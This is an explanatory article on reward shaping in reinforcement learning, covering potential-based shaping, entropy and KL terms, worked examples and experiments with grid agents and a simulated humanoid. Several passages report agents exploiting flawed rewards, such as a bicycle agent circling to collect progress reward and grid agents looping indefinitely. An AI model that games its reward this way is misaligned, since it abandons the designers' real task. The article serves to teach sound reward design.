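# Reward shaping, entropy bonuses and temperature annealing: which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policy

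## Rewards, policies and the meaning of an unchanged optimum

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that makes a sequence of decisions, by giving it numerical rewards. The agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In principle the reward only has to specify the task, say 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 for every other move. But an agent that must first find the exit by accident may learn very slowly, so designers add further terms. Reward shaping adds reward for signs of progress. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, so that it goes on trying alternatives. A KL penalty, common in the training of language models, lowers the reward when the model drifts away from a fixed reference model.

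With any such term, the agent trains on one reward while the designer still cares about another, the task reward, so the agent may not learn the original task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for making progress towards a goal. The agent rode in circles, repeatedly collecting the progress reward without going to the goal.

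That failure prompted Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, to ask which additions are safe. They found that an addition is safe if it equals the change in a "potential", a number attached to each state, from the start of a move to its end. Entropy bonuses have no such guarantee. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, by Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, states that regularisation, the general name for terms of this kind, changes the optimal policy. Understanding either result requires some vocabulary and a precise meaning for "preserve".

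### States, actions and returns

A task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a,s'), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. If π(left|s) = 0.7, the agent goes left on 70% of its visits to s.

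The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In a worked example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return, and one that arrives after 17 steps contributes 0.84. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward sooner, and it also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. An episodic task ends when the agent enters a terminal state, which gives no further reward. If the task's length has a known limit, the designer can set γ = 1 and add up the rewards without discounting.

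A policy's true return is its expected return counting only task rewards, whatever reward the agent trained on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher true return. There can be many optimal policies, since two actions may be equally good, so the theorems refer to a set of them.

The value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-value Qπ(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage is the difference, Qπ(s,a) − Vπ(s). If a policy flips a fair coin between two actions with Q-values of 10 and 8, the state has value 9 and the actions have advantages of +1 and −1.

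For optimal policies these functions carry a star, and they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, where E is the average over possible next states:

Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γ max over a' of Q*(s',a') ], with V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a).

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. For example, at γ = 0.9, an action with a reward of 1 that leads to a state with a value of 10 has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Any policy that always takes an action with the highest Q* is optimal. Q* and V* are unique even when the optimal policy is not. Because a reward added to one transition also raises the values of the states leading up to it, even a small bonus can change a decision many steps earlier for the worse.

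### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a policy's choice is in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), summed over the actions.

A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. A fair choice between two actions has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.69, a 90/10 choice has about 0.33, and a fair choice among four has ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The maximum entropy grows with the number of actions, so a state with more actions can give a larger entropy bonus.

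The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)].

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference agree. For a 90/10 policy and a 50/50 reference it is about 0.37. The order matters, because swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. If the policy uses an action to which the reference gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite.

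Geist and colleagues point out that a policy's KL divergence from a uniform reference equals ln|A| minus the policy's entropy, where |A| is the number of actions. The numbers above agree, since 0.69 − 0.33 gives 0.37 when the subtraction is done before rounding. So when every state has the same number of actions, rewarding entropy and penalizing divergence from the uniform policy differ only by a constant per step.

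A shaping reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, so it can be added to an MDP's reward function R(s,a,s'). An entropy bonus depends on the policy's probabilities for all the actions in a state, including those the agent did not take. This is one reason why the theory of shaping does not apply to entropy bonuses without changes.

### Four things that "preserved" can mean

An unchanged optimum most commonly means that the changed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the task reward, which is also the sense behind the term "policy invariance". For a single, fully known task this is a loose requirement. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which rewards meet it. A reward keeps the optimal set exactly when some function Ψ of the states, which serves as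 the new value function, satisfies two conditions in every state s. For each action that was optimal under the task reward, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ(s). For every other action, that sum must be less than Ψ(s). Constructing a reward this way requires knowing the optimal actions, and a designer who already knew them would have little need of learning.

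A stricter meaning is that the changed reward ranks all policies in the same order as the task reward. Take a task with a single decision among three actions worth 3, 2 and 1. A new reward that makes them worth 3, 1 and 2 leaves the best action best, but an agent that fails to find it will now choose the third action over the second, although the third is worst for the task. Skalse and colleagues write that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order, because practical algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the global optimum.

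The ranking changes easily because it includes random policies. Suppose the reward for the middle action rises from 2 to 2.5. The three actions stay in the same order, but a coin flip between the best and worst actions, which used to tie with the middle action, now ranks below it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists all the changes that preserve the ranking in a given task: potential-based shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward, and combinations of these.

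One might expect a safe addition to come in two grades, then, a weaker one for the optimal set and a stronger one for the ranking. For a term that has to be safe whatever the task reward is, the two grades turn out to be the same. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, have a short proof:

1. Suppose that adding F never changes the optimal set, for any task reward.
2. Then it does not do so when the task reward is zero everywhere. Under a zero reward every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone.
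3. Policies that are all optimal under F all have the same expected return under F. Call it C.
4. Adding F to any task reward therefore raises the return of every policy by C, and the ranking stays as it was.

The gap between the two meanings opens only when a designer exploits facts about the particular task reward.

Both meanings concern the problem that the agent faces. A third concerns the policy that an algorithm has reached when training stops, and an unchanged optimum guarantees much less about that policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives an example in which an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects them after each step. The shaping term used V* as the potential, which should be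 the best possible hint about states, because every optimal move then has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other move has a negative one.

When the estimates started at 0, the agent converged fast, though its performance took longer to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With estimates starting at 1, every untried action looks better than it is, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. With estimates starting at −1, almost any action looks good once tried, so the agent can keep repeating a poor one it tried early. The optimal policies were the same in all three cases.

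The last meaning concerns the speed of learning. Designers use shaping to speed up learning, not to keep its speed unchanged, but people easily mistake a guarantee about the optimum for a promise about speed. Bahrpeyma treats these as separate questions, with established answers on whether a solution to the changed task still solves the original one, but only partial answers on whether the changed task is easier to solve. Shaping can also slow learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning a potential-based term has the same effect as a different set of starting estimates, and warned that estimates below the true values can make the time needed to find a goal exponential in the size of the task.

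Shaping can also provably help a learner. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai et al., 2022) criticises earlier theory for mostly stopping at policy invariance, and analyses a learner that starts with a rough estimate of V* as a hint. In the paper's example, an agent that starts in the middle of a maze has to search both halves without a hint, but with a good one it can ignore the half that does not contain the goal. The paper's bound on the return lost during learning depends mainly on the states that the hint fails to rule out, which may be a small fraction of all states. However, the algorithm uses the hint to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its value estimates, so the result is not a theorem about potential-based terms. The paper also remarks that designers rarely use potential-based shaping in practice and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may be biased.

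The theorems about potential-based shaping concern the optimal set and the ranking. Entropy bonuses generally do change the optimal set, so the useful theorems about them concern how much true return the agent gives up by following the soft-optimal policy (the one that maximises return plus entropy bonus), and whether that loss vanishes as the weight on entropy falls. Experiments on simulated robots and language models mostly measure the policy that a run reached and how long it took, so neither a high score nor a low one shows whether the optimum changed.

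### The two-route task

A small MDP with no discounting (γ = 1) can show most of these effects with exact numbers. The agent starts in state S and chooses between two actions, both with zero immediate reward. "Narrow" leads to state N, where the only action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Wide" leads to state W, where each of four actions gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode.

The Bellman equation gives the optimal values by working backwards from the end:

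| State | Action | Q* | V* of the state | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | the only action | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| W | any of the four | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S | narrow | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | wide | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Narrow is the optimal choice, and taking the wide route costs 0.5.

A policy that takes the narrow route with probability p has a true return of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p, so a coin flip at S has a return of 0.75. Since the return depends only on p, so does the ranking of policies, and the optimal policies are exactly those with p = 1, whatever they would do in W. The wide route earns half the reward of the narrow one. It has four ways to finish instead of one, but the extra choice adds nothing to the task reward.

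## Why potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded the bicycle agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent therefore rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

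### A reward that an agent can collect for ever

In a 2016 lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Toryn Klassen reproduced the fault in a task small enough to check by hand. Four states stand in a row, with the goal to the right of the last one. The move into the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives −1, and there is no discounting. To encourage the agent to head for the goal, the designer adds 3 to each of the three moves that lead right from one state to the next. A step right now gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so a round trip between two neighboring states gives 1. Walking straight to the goal gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. An agent that moves back and forth between two states exceeds that total after 107 round trips and can keep collecting reward indefinitely.

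Discounting limits the total reward an agent can collect by repeating a loop, but that limit can be high. At γ = 0.99, moving back and forth forever between the first two states has a return of about 51, and walking to the goal is still better at about 103. At γ = 0.999, the loop's return rises to about 501 and the walk's to only about 106, so the loop is better.

Subtracting 3 from the reward for each move to the left fixes this. The round trip then has a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer changed the reward.

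Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give a general formula for the fault in a bonus that rewards every rise in a potential but does not penalize falls. The rises and falls cancel around a closed loop, so the total bonus for one lap is half the sum of the absolute changes in potential. This total is positive unless the potential is constant around the loop.

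They also tested such a bonus in experiments, having fixed the conditions and statistical tests in advance. The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only opening in a wall or a strip of lava, and could see only a small area around it. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy directly in small steps. Reaching the goal earned less than 1. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round, and repeating this endlessly could earn a discounted bonus of about 2. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every episode. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same measure of distance in a potential-based term, 17 of 20 runs learned the task, counting a run as a failure if its final success rate was below 10%.

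### The theorem and two proofs of it

Ng, Harada and Russell turned the idea of charging for the way back into a theorem. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to every transition the shaping reward

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

With potential-based shaping, every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal for the task reward alone, and vice versa. For tasks without discounting, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also requires that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, wherever it starts. In Klassen's example, the four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9.

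The factor γ is there because the agent reaches s' one step later than s. Its purpose becomes clear when one adds up the discounted shaping rewards of a run, as Jenner and colleagues do. For three steps the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing as T grows. If the run ends in a terminal state, the term is zero as long as the designer gives terminal states a potential of 0. Either way,

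return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose its starting state, so it cannot influence Φ(s₀). Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the optimal policies do not change.

The same sum applies to loops. A loop of L steps that starts and ends in s collects γᴸΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is zero without discounting and slightly positive with discounting and a negative potential. Even when it is positive, the agent gains nothing overall by looping, unlike in the bicycle example. Suppose Φ(s) = −1. An agent that goes straight from s to a terminal state collects shaping rewards worth 1 in total. An agent that goes round the loop first collects 1 − γᴸ on the way, then the same 1 delayed by L steps, which is worth γᴸ, so its total is also 1.

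The second proof works on the Bellman optimality equation and shows what happens to each Q-value. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the original task:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γ max over a' of Q*(s',a') ] − Φ(s).

Now add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and take it away again. The subtraction can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s') is the same for every action a':

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of (Q*(s',a') − Φ(s')) ].

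The first three terms in the brackets are the task reward plus the shaping reward, so the function Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman optimality equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution, so this function is the shaped task's Q*. Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every action in state s by the same amount, so the optimal actions stay the same.

The identity holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy too, and so do Vπ'(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s) and everything that follows from it:

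- Advantages stay the same. In the earlier coin-flip example, a potential of 3 lowers the Q-values from 10 and 8 to 7 and 5 and the value of the state from 9 to 6, so the advantages are still +1 and −1.
- From a given start, the ranking of all policies stays the same, including the bad ones. If the start is random, every policy loses the average potential of the starting states.
- A nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. If training on the shaped reward produces a policy whose return is 0.1 below the best possible, its true return is also 0.1 below the best possible.

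*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that potential-based shaping keeps the policies in the same order whether or not the potential is correct, so a designer can use a guess.

### A bad potential and an unsafe bonus in the two-route task

In the two-route task, the narrow route has a return of 1 and the wide route has a return of 0.5. Suppose a designer wrongly thinks the wide route is promising and sets Φ(W) = 1, with a potential of 0 everywhere else.

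| Transition | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to N | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| N to the end | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| S to W | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| W to the end | 0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.5 |

The agent receives 1 when it enters W and loses 1 when it leaves. The narrow route still totals 1 and the wide route 0.5.

If the designer instead adds a bonus of 1 for entering W and never subtracts it later, the wide route has a return of 1.5, which is higher than the narrow route's. A policy that goes narrow with probability p now has a return of 1.5 − 0.5p, while its true return is 0.5 + 0.5p. The bonus has reversed the ranking of policies, so an agent that learns the new task perfectly will have the lowest possible true return.

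### No other form is safe in every task

A plain bonus of 0.4 for entering W would not have changed the optimal policy, since the wide route would have come to 0.9. So a term that is not potential-based can leave the optimum unchanged in some tasks. But Ng, Harada and Russell proved that for any such term, the optimum does change under some combination of transition probabilities and task reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states that other changes may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

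The total of F over a run shows why. Jenner and colleagues prove that, in discounted tasks that never end, if this total depends only on the starting state, then F is the potential-based term of some bounded potential. Any other F must therefore have different totals on two runs from the same state. A designer who knows nothing about the transitions cannot rule out that one policy collects more of F than another.

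We can then construct a task reward whose optimal policies change when F is added. Let the task reward be −F/2. The best policies for this task collect as little of F as possible. Adding F turns the reward into +F/2, so the best policies now collect as much of F as possible, and no policy can be optimal for both rewards. For example, if F is a bonus of 1 for entering W, the task reward is −0.5 for taking the wide route and 0 otherwise. The narrow route is better under this task reward, at 0 against −0.5, but adding the bonus raises the wide route's total to +0.5 and makes it the better route.

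The 1999 result covers a designer who knows nothing about the transitions, not even that the agent cannot jump from one end of a maze to the other. Someone designing a grid task would normally know that much, and be unsure only about where the walls are or how often a move fails. Jenner and colleagues show that this knowledge, although it rules out many transition models, does not make any more kinds of shaping safe under a fairly mild condition: whenever a state has two possible next states, the designer cannot rule out that one action leads to the first and a different action to the second.

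### What a potential can do for learning

Adding a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the reason to add one is to make that policy easier to find. With the ideal potential, Φ = V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is V*(s) − V*(s) = 0, so the choice between actions depends only on the immediate shaped reward. In the two-route task, the potentials are then 1 for S, 1 for N and 0.5 for W. The step to N gives a reward of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the step to W gives 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. These rewards are the advantages of the two actions, and the agent receives them immediately. In a task with random transitions, the agent still has to average the rewards over several tries.

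A designer who knew V* would have solved the task already, so the practical advice is to approximate it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a pole balancing on a cart, where the only task reward is a penalty for crashing. If the potential falls as the pole tips over, the agent is penalized for tipping long before it has learned from crashes that tipping is bad.

The 1999 experiments used rough estimates of this kind. In the first, described in Klassen's lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward of −1 for every step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent trying to move towards the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so from d squares away it should need about d/0.8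 steps. Ng, Harada and Russell used −d/0.8 as the potential, and half of that in other runs.

In a second experiment, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, so the state had to record how many it had collected. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. This formula assumes that the five legs of the journey are about equally long and that the agent is halfway along the current one. The potential is therefore −0.9t at the beginning and −0.1t on the last leg. Further runs used a more finely tuned estimate. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports "substantial reductions in learning time" from potentials based on distances and subgoals.

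Those grids had no walls, so the distance to the goal was the length of the shortest path. With a wall in the way, a potential based on straight-line distance can lead the agent to the wrong side of it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the straight-line potential with one based on the shortest path around obstacles. They scored each run by the area under its success curve. This area lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the sooner the agent learns. The table gives the average of ten runs for each combination of task and field of view.

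| Task | View (squares) | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava | 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall | 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall | 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In each row, the optimum is essentially the same in all three columns, but the scores differ widely. On the lava task, the unshaped agent mostly failed because it did not find the opening, and the shortest-path potential leads straight through it. On the wall task, shaping had little room to improve the score. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning reliably slower than no shaping, and three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not find out why those three failed.

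### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

The proof by Wiewiora that shaping and initialisation are equivalent helps to explain why a potential can either speed up learning or slow it down. It compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with a table of estimates Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the task reward, but starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). Both go through the same sequence of states, actions and task rewards. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate by a fixed fraction of the error

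r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a') − Q(s,a).

On the first step, the shaped agent's reward r includes an extra γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The other agent's estimates include an extra Φ(s') for the next state, which the formula multiplies by γ, and an extra Φ(s) for the current state, which the formula subtracts. Both agents therefore compute the same error and change their estimates by the same amount. Their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), so by induction the same argument applies to every later step.

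The difference of Φ(s) does not affect behaviour if the agent chooses by comparing the estimates within a state, as most agents do. Some always take the action with the highest estimate, some do so except for an occasional random move, and some pick actions with probabilities that depend on the differences between the estimates. In all these cases the two agents choose each action with the same probability. Wiewiora concludes that a designer whose agent keeps a table should put the potential into the table at the start instead of shaping the reward. This may not be possible with a continuous range of states, where shaping may still be useful.

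In the two-route task, for example, setting the misleading potential Φ(W) = 1 has the same effect as starting with an estimate of 1 for each of the four actions in W and 0 for everything else. Suppose the agent replaces its old estimate completely with each new result, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and happens to go wide first. On each of its first four trips, it will go wide, try a different action in W, and find that the action gives a reward of only 0.5. Its estimate for the wide route drops from 1 to 0.5 only on the fifth trip. The estimate for the narrow route is still 0 at that point, so the agent needs some random moves to discover that the narrow route is worth 1.

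PPO has a critic instead of a table of Q-values. The critic is a learned estimate of the value of each state, which PPO uses to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the shaping reward cancels out of this calculation if the critic's estimates are lower by Φ. So an agent with shaping whose critic starts at zero gets the same training signal as an agent without shaping whose critic starts at Φ. The match is exact only under certain conditions. One is that the training software does not rescale the rewards, but in their experiments it did.

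### A test on a humanoid robot

A larger test comes from robotics, where designers commonly add terms for good posture directly to the reward at every step. In 2023 Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared this practice with potential-based shaping in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to run, with the policy controlling ten leg joints. The baseline reward encouraged the robot to follow speed and turning commands, and penalized such things as jerky movements, high torques and falling over. The extra terms concerned an upright body, a body height of about 0.6 m, and straight, symmetrical legs. There were three groups of ten runs. The first received the extra terms directly. The second used them as potentials, which added reward only when the robot's posture improved and subtracted it when the posture got worse. The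 third did not use them at all. The comparison counted only the baseline reward.

All three groups reached a similar level. The potential-based runs did slightly better and got there slightly sooner, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. Their final rewards also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, against 1.905 with direct terms and 2.025 with the baseline alone. The two kinds of terms differed more when the experimenters varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With high weights on the direct terms, the robot pursued posture at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright body did particular harm, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. The potential-based terms worked about equally well over the whole range. Even at the tuned weights, the direct terms held the robot at an average height of 0.596 m, close to the specified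 0.6 m, while with potentials it settled at 0.639 m.

These results fit the theorem but do not test it exactly. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they used Φ(s') − Φ(s), although the agent still discounted its rewards with γ = 0.99. This differs from the correct term by (1 − γ)Φ(s'), so the robot still received one hundredth of the potential as a direct bonus at every step. The optimal policy could therefore change, though probably much less than with the direct terms, because the bonus is so small. Potential-based shaping appeals to designers because the weights need less tuning and any direct term that depends only on the state can be converted into a potential in one line.

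### What else a change of reward can preserve

A potential-based term keeps the optimal policies but shifts the Q-values, so whether it is harmless depends on what you want to compute from the reward. Skalse and colleagues worked out whether it is harmless for a range of things computed from the reward, assuming a single task with fixed transition probabilities. In the table, "redistribution" means moving reward among the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward. A "run" means a complete run, from a starting state onwards, unless the table calls it partial.

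| Object | Changes of reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Q-values, of a given policy or of the optimal ones | Redistribution |
| Soft-optimal policy at a given temperature | Redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| Set of optimal policies | All changes that satisfy the two conditions on Ψ in the first section; these include redistribution, potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant |
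| Return of each run | Potential-based shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states |
| Preferences between lotteries over runs, by expected return | Potential-based shaping with the same Φ in all starting states, and multiplication by a positive constant |
| Probabilities with which a noisy judge prefers one partial run to another | None |

The table leaves out changes to the rewards of transitions that can never occur, which make no difference to any of these objects.

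The rows about runs have conditions on the starting states because shaping lowers a run's return by the potential of the state where it began. Suppose one run starts in a state with potential 0 and has a return of 3, and another starts in a state with potential 5 and has a return of 4. The second is better under the task reward, but after shaping the returns are 3 and −1. The optimal policies do not change, since the policy does not affect where a run starts. But comparing the shaped returns of runs from different starting states could lead to the wrong conclusion. Comparisons of partial runs are even more sensitive, because a single transition counts as a partial run and any change to its reward affects them.

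Redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged even though it is usually not potential-based. This is consistent with the 1999 result because redistribution requires the designer to have the right transition probabilities, whereas potential-based shaping works without any knowledge of them. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the designer adds 1 to the reward for arriving in A and −1 to the reward for arriving in B. The expected reward of the action stays the same, and so do all the Q-values. But if the action actually leads to A 90% of the time, the change adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to its value, which may be enough to make a bad action look like the best one.

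## Conditions on which the guarantee depends

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy because the shaping rewards in a run cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Small implementation details can prevent this cancellation, such as the potential assigned to the last state or when the program looks up a potential.

### The end of an episode

When an episode ends after N steps, its discounted shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), but its actions determine where and when the episode ends, so γᴺΦ(s_N) can change the optimal policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no task reward but has a potential of 1000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for entering them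 are 100 + 10γ and 1000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The same thing can happen in the two-route task. Suppose the two routes end in different terminal states, and the designer gives the terminal state after W a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. The last step of the wide route then gives 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5, more than the narrow route's 1. When W itself had the potential of 1, that 1 was subtracted from the agent's reward when it left W. The agent never leaves a terminal state, so here it keeps the extra reward.

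Giving every terminal state a potential of 0 fixes this. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the final shaping reward to zero instead, but that only moves the problem to the state before the terminal one. With Φ(W) = 1 and no shaping reward on the last move, the agent would gain 1 for entering W and never lose it.

Giving all terminal states the same potential is also safe without discounting, provided every run ends, because every run then receives the same extra amount. With discounting, that amount depends on when the run ends. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) contains an unintended example. In its test task, two moves forward earn a reward of 1, and the only other action gives a reward of −0.1 and sends the agent back to the start. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 in every state, the reported best return fell from 0.9 to 0.71. With a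 terminal potential of 0, it would have fallen by exactly 1, to −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the leftover term, γ² × 1.

The optimal policy stayed the same for all four potentials tested, but a constant potential of −5 would have changed it. Every step would then give a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. Walking straight to the end would have a return of 1.85, while staying at the start forever would have a return of 4. The agent would therefore learn never to finish, even though a constant potential gives no information about the task.

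Time limits create terminal states that are easy to overlook. Grześ points out that the state where a time limit stops a run is terminal for that run, even if the agent passes through it in others. The program therefore has to use a potential of 0 when the time limit is reached and can use the normal potential otherwise. This makes the potential depend on time, as *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting. If the program omits the final zero, a run that stops 3 squares short of the goal scores 7 more than one that stops 10 squares short, although both have failed.

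Some designers deliberately use non-zero terminal potentials. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks in which only the goal gives a reward. With terminal potentials of 0, all runs from the same start that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper's method keeps the terminal potentials non-zero, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

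The rule is different when the task could continue past the limit and the run stops only for convenience, for example because someone has to reset a robot. A learner may then add its own estimate of the value of the last state. In the shaped task the correct estimate is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), and its −Φ(s_N) term, once discounted, cancels the leftover γᴺΦ(s_N). The program should therefore keep the potential of the last state, because setting it to 0 would introduce the same kind of error that doing so prevents when the limit is part of the task.

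A terminal potential of 0 can also reward the agent for failing. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an agent that has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. The potentials are negative until the episode ends, so breaking a decoration, which ends the episode in failure, gives a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. The agent gains no overall advantage from this, because continuing would have given it the same discounted total of shaping rewards. But early in training, before it has learned the value of continuing, the reward for failing can mislead it.

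### The discount factor

The γ in the shaping reward has to be the one with which the agent discounts its rewards. If the designer uses another factor γ′, the shaping reward is

γ′Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s').

The bracketed part cancels over a run as usual. The rest directly rewards being in high-potential states, like the bonus that remained in the humanoid experiment.

That bonus was small, but an agent can keep collecting it for a long time. Suppose γ = 0.99, and the agent starts in a state with potential 0 and moves into a room with potential 10. It can stay in the room and earn no task reward, or leave, which ends the episode with a task reward of 5. The table gives the discounted return of each choice.

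| Shaping reward | Enter and leave at once | Enter and stay forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.95 | 0 |
| 0.99Φ(s') − Φ(s) | 4.95 | 0 |
| Φ(s') − Φ(s) | 5.05 | 10 |

With the correct factor, the agent receives 9.9 for entering and loses 0.1 on every step that it stays. If it stays forever, these discounted losses total 9.9. With the wrong factor, the agent loses nothing by staying but would lose 10 on leaving, so it never leaves.

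Grześ notes that a designer who uses Φ(s') − Φ(s) in a discounted task can still preserve the optimal policy, but only by fitting the shaping reward to the task's transition probabilities. Rewards written by people or programs often leave out the discount. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward code for grid and robot tasks. They say such code is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, partly because of the missing discount.

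### Potentials that change during training

A good potential is hard to write down in advance, so many methods learn one while the agent is training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this can be safe. They add a time to each potential and use the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t' the time at which it arrived in s'. When the agent leaves a state, it pays back the potential that the state had on arrival, even if the potential has changed since. The terms therefore cancel in pairs as before, and only −Φ(s₀,t₀) is left.

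This sum does not require the potential to converge. Devlin and Kudenko used random potentials that never stabilise to set out to show that the agent can converge even when the potential does not, which some researchers had thought impossible. If every potential is a fresh draw from the same distribution, the shaping rewards average out to those of a fixed potential equal to the distribution's mean. However, a changing potential is not equivalent to a set of starting estimates, because estimates set before training cannot include later changes to the potential.

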